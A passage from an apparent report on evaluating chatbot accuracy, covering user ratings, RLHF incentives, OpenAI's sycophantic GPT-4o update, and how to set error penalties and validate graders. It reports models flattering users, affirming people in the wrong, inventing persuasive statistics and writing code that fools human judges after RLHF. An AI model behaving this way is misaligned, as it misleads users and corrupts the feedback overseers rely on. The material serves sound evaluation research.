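The paper states that nobody compared the ratings with a fact-check of the chatbots' answers, and it warns against using the scale to detect hallucinations. People can give consistent ratings and still be wrong if they believe fluent falsehoods. A company therefore can't use a score of 80 to claim that its chatbot hallucinates less than a rival's with a score of 60. The low score for deceptiveness shows that participants felt unsure they could recognize falsehoods, but it doesn't show how many they missed.

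A person who has seen no errors has no obvious way to rate the statement "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize". If they choose the middle option for it and for the statement about getting more accurate answers, and the most favorable option for every other statement, the chatbot scores 90 out of 100. It gets this score whether it made no mistakes or made mistakes that the person didn't notice.

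The paper proposes a test of whether the scale tracks real errors. Researchers would collect at least 200 rated conversations and have experts check the claims in them. The authors expect a correlation of at least 0.40 between the ratings and the share of claims that are true, and say that the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.20. Even a strong correlation might not hold in everyday use if participants again chose subjects they knew, since people also ask chatbots about things they can't judge.

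### When average trust rises

Among Americans who have seen AI search summaries, the share who trust them at least some rose from 53% to 58% in a year. Part of that rise could come from a change in who was counted. Figures in Eddy (2026), *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, imply that the share of adults who ever see the summaries grew from 74% to 83%, so the second trust figure includes many people whom the first would have left out.

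Even if the same people came to trust the summaries more, that could be good or bad. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users accept 50 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. As their trust grows, they accept ten more answers. Those ten could all be right, giving users ten more true beliefs and no false ones, or all wrong, in which case users would now accept every error the system makes. Answers to a survey question about trust in general could show the same rise in both cases.

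A rise in trust is also welcome if people have noticed that the system improved, and so is a fall if they had trusted it too much. Surveys can still answer questions that accuracy tests can't, such as what people expect from AI, whether they would use it and what puts them off. Combined with an accuracy test, they can also reveal undeserved distrust. If an audit found chatbots to be as accurate as major health websites, the gap in Pew's ratings between 18% for chatbots and 48% for the websites would mean that many people underrate chatbots, overrate the websites, or both. Without such an audit, researchers can't rule out that the gap is entirely justified.

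## User ratings, preference votes and training on approval

Pollsters ask people what they think of chatbots in general, whereas developers collect opinions on individual answers and use some of them to train their models. If users approve of a false answer because it reads well or agrees with them, that training can make similar answers more common.

### How approval becomes a reward

Before OpenAI releases a new version of ChatGPT's model, it tries the model on a small number of users in an A/B test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Usage patterns can include retention (whether people keep coming back). None of these measures requires anyone to check whether an answer is correct.

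User ratings and votes can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Since people can't score every reply a model writes during this training, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters consistently make some mistake, such as preferring a longer answer to a better one, the reward model can learn the same mistake, and training can transfer it to the model that people use.

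### Ratings from people who miss errors

Users choose whether to rate an answer, and many don't. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where people question two anonymous models with web search and can vote for the better reply. In seven weeks the site collected 24,069 conversations but only 12,652 votes, and the researchers caution that the voters may not represent the wider population. People in an ordinary chat probably rate even less often, because they came only for an answer.

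A larger problem is that people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. The table compares three hypothetical chatbots that each give 10,000 answers. In each case, 2% of users who see nothing wrong click thumbs up, and 10% of those who notice an error click thumbs down.

| | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of clicks that are thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
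| Original model | 1,000 | 200 | 196 | 20 | 91% |
| More accurate model | 500 | 100 | 198 | 10 | 95% |
| More persuasive model | 1,000 | 100 | 198 | 10 | 95% |

The second model makes half as many errors as the first. The third makes as many as the first, but its errors are harder to notice. Users give the second and third models identical ratings, so a developer who saw only those ratings would conclude that both had improved equally on the first.

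Users can also mark down a true answer, such as a correct refusal of a refund or an honest "I don't know".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

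The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The weight given to approval can determine which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose a blunt, correct reply scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering, wrong one scores 0 and 0.9. If approval makes up half of the total reward, the correct reply earns more (0.70 against 0.45), but if it makes up 80%, the flattering reply earns more (0.72 against 0.52).

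OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations required for a launch specifically measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

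The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same clicks as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them whether or not it has become more honest. The expert testers were a more independent check, since they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behavior.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

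OpenAI published two accounts within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, train against sycophancy and give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

In its second account, on May 2, OpenAI announced changes to how it approves a launch. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

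The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be unfit for release. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account includes a test of the update without the reward based on that data.

### Why users might like a sycophantic model

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer a model that takes their side. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

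In one example reported by The Decoder, a person had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

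Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the sycophantic AI, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the live chat, they became 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some called the sycophantic model "objective" or "honest".

The experiments had no neutral reply, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. In either case, a developer who trains on ratings would reward sycophancy more. Participants also only said how willing they were to return, so nobody knows how far sycophancy would raise actual retention.

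One of the experiments also varied the style of the replies. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on perceived quality or willingness to return, while agreement raised both. Removing the compliments and emojis but leaving the agreement would therefore probably not solve the problem.

These were personal disputes, which have no answer key. Earlier research found that raters had similar preferences for other kinds of answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies as evidence that raters approve flawed answers that are sycophantic (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues) or assertive (Tom Hosking and colleagues).

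### Citations, length and formatting in votes

Votes between two models can reveal which features of a reply people reward. Miroyan and colleagues used a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, with an extra term for a feature such as length. If *P* is the chance that model A's reply wins, then

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* + *βx*

where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores and *x* measures how much more of the feature A's reply has. The coefficient *β* shows how strongly the feature goes with winning. If it is zero, the feature makes no difference.

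The table gives the coefficients for replies in Search Arena. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the coefficients, that a reply wins if it has a one-unit advantage in the feature and the two models have equal scores. The units are standardized differences, not words or single citations.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58% |
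| Length, prompts asking for a fact | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning users' votes almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning or losing. A language model classified the citations by splitting the replies from about 800 conversations into claims and comparing each claim with the page it cited.

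Many of the irrelevant citations looked plausible. Some were on a related subject, and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source. Voters would have had to open and read the cited page to notice, and most of them probably didn't. But the analysis is correlational, so replies with many irrelevant citations may also have been better in ways the formula doesn't include.

Voters sometimes had good reasons for preferences that look careless. Replies that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, perhaps partly because Wikipedia is a poor source for some questions. In one case, a voter who asked about sports news preferred a reply that cited a news outlet with more recent information to one based on Wikipedia.

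Length and formatting also affect votes on Chatbot Arena, the larger site to which Search Arena belongs. LMSYS, which ran the site, used the same kind of formula to correct its ranking for length and markdown (codes for headings, bold type and lists), and the ranking changed (*Does style matter?*, 2024). For example, if model A beats model B 58% of the time and its replies are usually one unit longer, a length coefficient of 0.334 would account for nearly all of that lead, and the corrected ranking would put the two models about level.

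Such a correction can go too far, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as covering a point that a shorter one missed. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges a similar problem with its later correction for sentiment, because a positive tone may go with better answers. These corrections also cannot offset the appeal of a false answer that has the same length, formatting and tone as a true one.

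Developers can also train models to win votes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customized "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from the site quoted in Willison (2025). The site said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policies in response.

### Training on what looks right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. The reading task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the programming task had 10, all students with Python experience.

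The rewards came from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, a reward model trained on people's judgments of this kind of reading task, and, for programming, the two simplest tests for each problem. The simple tests stood in for human judgment because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few easy tests. None of the rewards came from the people in the final evaluation.

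| | Change in share of outputs judged correct | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgments of the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges approved more outputs after training, although the models' accuracy barely changed. The trained reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented evidence that people found more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

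*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the training. The reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given at most 482 tokens of each passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000. This was too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The original paper's first author replied that the judges in earlier research had also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help.

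Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, its accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage probably explains most of the gain.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues does not affect the finding that people given three minutes accepted about two-thirds of a persuasive model's wrong answers. But it makes the experiment weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two rewards, and they agree that training on user feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

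Their result is also an example of human feedback making a model more accurate, since the reward model was trained on people's votes. The same kind of reward raised accuracy to 72% with the passage but left it near 50% without it.

### Training for warmth

Companies can also train models directly for qualities they expect users to like, such as warmth. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm tone made people more likely to accept a wrong answer with the same factual content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that training for warmth can also make a model's answers less accurate.

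The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the rewritten replies, and compared them with the original models on four tests.

| Test | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 points |
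| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 4.9 points |

After controlling for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise at 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects them, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and says they are right. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

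To check whether any retraining would have caused the same increase in errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave somewhat shorter answers, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

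A developer could easily miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. MMLU questions are multiple-choice and mention no feelings or mistaken beliefs, so they give a model little opportunity to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more elaborate training that rewards accuracy along with warmth. The experiment shows that warmth training can reduce accuracy, but not by how much in the chatbots people use today. It also involved no user ratings, so it doesn't show that training on approval would make a model warmer.

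### When approval tracks truth

User feedback catches some errors. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". In Search Arena, three experts compared 100 pairs of replies. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Full agreement was unlikely because only the user knew exactly what they wanted.

Voters also favored web search when they asked for facts. Miroyan and colleagues compared the same model with and without search on the general chat site, with citations hidden. Neither version had a significant lead over all 544 comparisons, but the version with search did significantly better on requests for a fact. Citations can't explain that preference, but the replies with search contained more precise dates, names and figures, which could have impressed voters even if some were wrong.

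Whether approval rewards the truth depends on how often raters detect a falsehood and on what they do when they don't. Suppose a rater compares a true answer with a false one. With probability *d* they detect the falsehood and choose the true answer. Otherwise they choose by style, and the false answer wins with probability *s*. The false answer then wins (1 − *d*)*s* of the time, so the true answer wins more often only if

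*d* > 1 − 1/(2*s*)

| Chance that the false answer wins on style | Share of falsehoods that raters must detect |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 0% |
| 60% | more than 17% |
| 80% | more than 37.5% |
| 100% | more than 50% |

If users like the style of a true answer and a false one equally, even occasional fact-checking favors the true one. But training can make false answers more appealing, so users must detect them more often for true answers to keep their advantage. It can also make false answers harder to recognize, so users detect fewer of them.

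Users are most likely to notice an error when the answer is easy to check. They can tell within seconds whether a spreadsheet formula runs or a restaurant is open, but would need time or expertise to check a drug interaction or a legal precedent. Training a model on user approval could therefore make it more accurate on questions that are easy to check but only more convincing on those that are hard to check.

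Expertise and tools make checking easier, but raters still have to check for the right errors. The judges in the programming task could run the code, yet faulty programs passed the three to five tests they typically wrote. Researchers have also tried giving raters AI-written critiques or letting them watch two models debate. Wen and colleagues point out that few of these studies have tested whether this help catches subtle, misleading errors. When they rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

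A rating also depends on when the user gives it. The Air Canada passenger might have given the chatbot a thumbs-up on the day it promised him a refund, and a thumbs-down after the airline refused to pay. Asking users again later would catch errors like that one, but not errors the user never discovers, as when someone credits a useless supplement with curing a cold that would have gone away anyway.

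## Choosing and reporting measures for a deployed system

User ratings leave out the errors that users miss, so a company that offers a chatbot also has to measure errors itself. Public tests can help it choose which models to try, but they use other people's questions and definitions of an error. The company still has to decide what counts as an error for its own users, and estimate how much harm an error does and how often users will catch one.

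### From a concept to a percentage

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. Their framework has four levels. For a hospital that wants a hallucination rate for a drug-dose assistant, they might look like this:

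- background concept: everything people might mean by "hallucination"
- systematized concept: an explicit definition, such as "a stated dose that differs from the hospital's drug guide"
- measurement instruments: the marking instructions, the grader model and the formula
- measurements: the resulting percentages

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to measurement instruments, without writing a definition that outsiders could dispute. If the hospital writes its definition first, a pharmacist can object, before anyone builds a grader, that a correct adult dose is dangerous in an answer about a child.

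The framework also includes seven kinds of evidence about validity. The examples in the table apply them to the dose assistant.

| Kind of validity | Evidence that would support the hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Face | Pharmacists find the definition and the marking reasonable |
| Content | The test covers all the important errors, such as wrong units as well as wrong numbers |
| Convergent | A separate expert review produces a similar rate |
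| Discriminant | The rate doesn't merely follow something else, such as the length of answers |
| Hypothesis | The rate is higher for rare drugs, if staff already know that the assistant does worse on them |
| Predictive | Versions with higher rates lead pharmacists to correct more prescriptions |
| Consequential | Using the rate doesn't push developers to make the assistant abstain on questions it could answer |

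*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes convergent validity as a correlation between the scores on benchmarks for the same ability, so two tests don't have to produce the same percentage. The spread in Gemini 3 Pro's four error rates, from 13.6% to 88%, is therefore not a problem in itself. It would be more worrying if two tests of short factual questions ranked the same models in very different orders. A weak correlation between scores on Vectara's summarization test and AA-Omniscience might be acceptable, since the first measures faithfulness and the second measures factuality.

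### Tests that measure something else

Many published benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the concepts they defined were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

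These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it is weaker evidence about commercial leaderboards.

Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers. A hospital test taken from a pharmacy exam could have the same problem if the exam used round body weights and one drug at a time.

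An automatic hallucination score can rate a doctor's answers worse than a chatbot's. Norman and colleagues collected answers to 64 questions about voting and medicine from GPT-3.5 Turbo and from a human expert in each field. They scored the answers with an automatic tool whose measures included a total hallucination score. GPT-3.5 had the worse total on voting, but on medicine the doctor's total was considerably worse than GPT-3.5's.

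By the tool's measure, the doctor's answers contained about three times as many factual claims as GPT-3.5's. He cited nothing, while GPT-3.5 often referred to medical sources or protocols. When the researchers pressed him for a source, he replied, "med school." The tool had penalized him for talking the way doctors talk to patients. The case study shows why an expert should help design the measure instead of only reviewing the results. It can't show how often such scores fail, because it included only one doctor and Norman and colleagues treated his answers as correct without checking them independently.

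Norman and colleagues want hallucination tests to be repeatable, open and specific to a field. A repeatable test lets developers measure progress privately instead of submitting many versions to a public leaderboard. In 2015, one team submitted 200 models to an image-recognition contest, more than all its rivals combined, which gave it many chances to score well by luck.

Developers can train on published test questions, so Bean and colleagues recommend holding some back. A hospital could publish its definitions, marking rules and a sample of questions, and keep the remaining questions private. This would let outsiders criticize the method without letting developers train on the whole test.

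### Avoidable falsehoods and misleading truths

Since no useful model avoids every falsehood, a standard has to separate excusable errors from inexcusable ones. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized that likelihood. The standard doesn't depend on intent, which helps decide whether a person lied but is hard to establish for a model. Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions could test systems before release and rule on disputed statements afterward, but warn that whoever controlled such institutions could use them for censorship.

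The consistency check in the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors are avoidable. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 of the 28 wrong answers per hundred SimpleQA questions, but also ten right ones. That trade is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. By that reasoning, most of the 28 errors would be negligent in a dose assistant. The standard tightens as better methods of catching errors make more of them avoidable.

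A system can mislead people without stating any falsehood. Li and colleagues argue that a model may combine accurate fragments into a misleading whole, which they call a "not inaccurate" blind spot in accuracy measures. Suppose someone already taking the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen asks about adding a cold remedy. The assistant replies that the remedy relieves headaches and that pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Both claims are true, but many cold remedies contain acetaminophen, so the person could take an overdose. A grader that checked each claim separately would give this answer a perfect score.

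One solution is to list the points that a safe answer must include, as Saturn did in its test of financial advice. Another is to show the answer to people like the intended users and ask them what they would do next. If several would take the cold remedy, the answer has failed, whatever its claim-level score. Both methods need more judgment than fact-checking does, so evaluators should report the results separately from the rate of false claims.

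### Setting the error penalty

Once the company has counts of right and wrong answers, it can choose between models by the value of their answers:

value = correct answers − *L* × wrong answers

Here *L* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, with "I don't know" worth 0. The table applies this to models A, B and C, introduced at the start. Per hundred questions, A gave 60 right answers and 36 wrong ones, B gave 45 right and 1 wrong, and C gave 90 right and 9 wrong.

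| Penalty *L* | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51 | 44.75 | 87.75 | C |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 81 | C |
| 5.6 | −141.6 | 39.4 | 39.6 | B and C about equal |
| 30 | −1,020 | 15 | −180 | B |
| 100 | −3,540 | −55 | −810 | none |

C beats B if the penalty *L* is below about 5.6, the point where 90 − 9*L* = 45 − *L*. A never beats C, because it has fewer right answers and more wrong ones. A beats B only if the penalty is below about 0.43 (15/35).

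For a trivia assistant, the harm of misleading a user about a film's release year might roughly equal the benefit of teaching them the right one. The penalty would then be near 1, and C would be the clear choice. If C were too expensive, B would still beat A, although many users would find B's 54 abstentions tiresome.

The penalty for a wrong answer from a dose assistant could start from the time that staff save or lose. Suppose a right answer saves a nurse two minutes with the drug guide, while one wrong dose in ten gets past both the nurse and the pharmacist and causes ten hours of extra care. A wrong answer then adds an average of 60 minutes of care, 30 times what a right one saves. With a penalty of 30, only B is worth using.

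That estimate leaves out the injury to the patient, so the real penalty should be higher. At penalties above 45, even B is worse than a system that always abstains. By the threshold formula, a penalty of 100 would require a model to be right on more than 99% of the questions it answered, and B is right on 97.8%. The hospital would then need a better model or a stronger check on the answers. It also shouldn't rely on B's single error in 100 questions, because if B's true rate were two errors per 100, its value at a penalty of 30 would be −15.

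The formula gives abstentions no penalty and all wrong answers the same penalty. If each abstention instead has a penalty of *k*, C scores higher than B until *L* reaches about 5.6 + 6.6*k*. With *k* = 0.5, for example, that point moves from 5.6 to about 8.9. A company can also give different errors different penalties, so that a tenfold overdose counts far more than a dose that is 5% too low. These penalties will always be partly guesswork, but the company can try a range of them and see whether its choice changes. A trivia company, for example, doesn't need a precise figure for *L*, because C is the best of the three at every value from 0 to 5.

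### Errors that users act on

A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it. The expected number of errors acted on is

errors acted on = wrong answers × chance that a user accepts a wrong answer

If C's users accept 80% of its 9 wrong answers per hundred questions, they act on 7.2 errors. If A's users are warier and accept only 15% of its 36, they act on 5.4, so the less accurate model leads to fewer user mistakes.

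However, A's users may also reject many of its right answers. A full account needs two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose C's users reject 5% of its right answers, and A's users reject 60%.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 15% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 60% | 5% |
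| Errors acted on | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Right answers acted on | 24 | 85.5 |

C's users act on 1.8 more errors than A's but 61.5 more right answers. A is the better choice only if the harm from acting on an error is more than about 34 times the benefit of acting on a right answer. A would have looked better on over-reliance alone, but so would a product that nobody believed, because users who reject every answer have an over-reliance rate of 0%, even though their under-reliance rate is 100%.

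The penalty for the dose assistant already accounts for over-reliance, because it is based on staff missing only one wrong dose in ten. Multiplying the wrong answers by 10% again would count the staff's checking twice. If the staff stopped checking, the penalty would rise from 30 to 300, even though the model's hallucination rate hadn't changed.

Usage logs rarely show whether someone believed an answer, so a company may need to run a trial using answers that experts have already marked as right or wrong. The share of wrong answers should be close to the real system's, because people who see errors in half the answers will soon become more careful. A trial of an assistant that suggests drug doses has to use simulated patients.

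The same prompt can produce different answers in different sessions, which complicates user studies. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) draw on four of their own studies, covering voice assistants in cars and image generators for designers. They recommend measuring trust separately from ease of use, and logging hallucinations and delays during each session. Researchers can then check whether a participant who lost trust had received a false answer or waited too long for a reply. Some researchers instead show everyone the same saved answers, which makes participants easier to compare but the conversation less realistic.

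The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also trying to combine evidence about systems and users. Its ARIA program, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI, uses metrics that combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST (2025) arranges the inputs in what it calls measurement trees, so an evaluator can examine the parts of an overall score. This is useful for measuring errors that users act on, because a poor model with careful users can produce the same total as a good model with careless users, and the two cases need different remedies.

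### Sampling questions by stakes

A company can begin by collecting the questions its users ask, removing private details, sorting the questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do, and drawing a random sample from each group. Suppose a hospital's assistant gets 9,000 routine questions a month, about matters such as meeting rooms, and 1,000 about doses. A random sample of 400 from all the questions would contain only about 40 about doses. The hospital should sample 400 from each group so that it has enough dose questions.

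If the assistant gets 1% of the routine questions wrong and 3% of the dose questions, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%

Pooling the two samples would give an error rate of 2%, because dose questions make up half of the sample but only a tenth of real use. Even the correct rate of 1.2% is a poor guide to harm. The assistant makes about 90 routine errors and 30 dose errors a month, so dose questions cause a quarter of the errors. If each routine error has a penalty of 1 and each dose error a penalty of 30, dose questions cause 91% of the harm. The hospital should therefore report the two rates separately.

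Sorting questions by difficulty is a poor substitute for sorting them by stakes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which analyzes tests of 22 language models, found that the difficulty labels question writers gave to hard science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Experts can say which wrong answers would hurt someone, but they may not be able to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

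### Expert labels and grader errors

Two pharmacists should independently mark each dose answer as right, wrong, incomplete or abstained, and a third should settle disagreements. Norman and colleagues estimate that expert advice costs several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour and five minutes an answer, having two pharmacists mark 400 answers would take about 67 hours of their combined time and cost $20,000. Norman and colleagues also point out that expert-written tests can be reused for many generations of models, although the hospital would have to update the test's answers when the drug guide changed.

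With a grader model, a company can afford to check many more answers, provided that it first compares the model's grades with the experts'. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

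Overall agreement between grader and experts isn't enough. If 3% of answers are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 97% of the time and finds no errors. The company needs the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, *d*, and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, *f*. If the grader flags a share *m* of all answers, the estimated true error rate is

(*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

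For example, if a grader flags 8% of answers, catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 4% of the right ones, the true error rate is about 4.7%, and nearly half of the flags are false alarms. The estimate is sensitive to mistakes in *f*, the share of right answers that the grader flags. If that share is really 6%, the error rate is only about 2.4%. The experts therefore have to mark plenty of right answers as well as wrong ones, including answers that the grader passed.

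NAAIMES's guide mostly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guide applies well to accuracy, but the hallucination rate partly measures a propensity to guess, which instructions can change. A test of that propensity should therefore use the product's exact instructions and settings, even if another prompt would produce better answers.

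### Reporting abstentions and uncertainty

Suppose the assistant answers 352 of the 400 dose questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 36. Its accuracy is 88%, its wrong-answer share is 3%, and its hallucination rate is 25% (12 of the 48 questions it didn't answer correctly). If a report gives all three counts instead of only one percentage, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

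The wrong-answer share also needs a confidence interval, because another 400 questions would probably produce a different number of errors. If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* the number of questions, Wilson's formula for a 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 12 errors in 400 questions, the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 7 to 21 errors. At a penalty of 30, the value of the assistant's answers could range from about +140 to −280, so the sample is too small to determine whether the hospital should use the assistant.

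NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A company that wants to know how its system will perform next month needs an estimate of generalized accuracy. This estimate has a wider confidence interval because it accounts for chance in which questions were sampled. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

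Asking each question several times makes either estimate more precise, but it can't replace a larger set of questions. NIST recommends a type of statistical model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Its examples include two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On the set about tables, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their success varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help most with tests like the table problems, while more repeats would help most with tests like the other set.

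NIST's other recent guidance is still in draft or is voluntary. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and invited comments until March 31. In August, NIST (2026) opened a broader evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, for comment until October 6.

### Testing again after updates

The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions, its search tool or the drug guide changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that a model's behavior can change within days. Some questions should stay the same to keep comparisons fair, and some should be new, because users' questions change and developers may have tuned the system to the old ones. If the grader changes, the new one should also mark the old answers, so that the hospital can tell a change in the assistant from a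 change in the marking.

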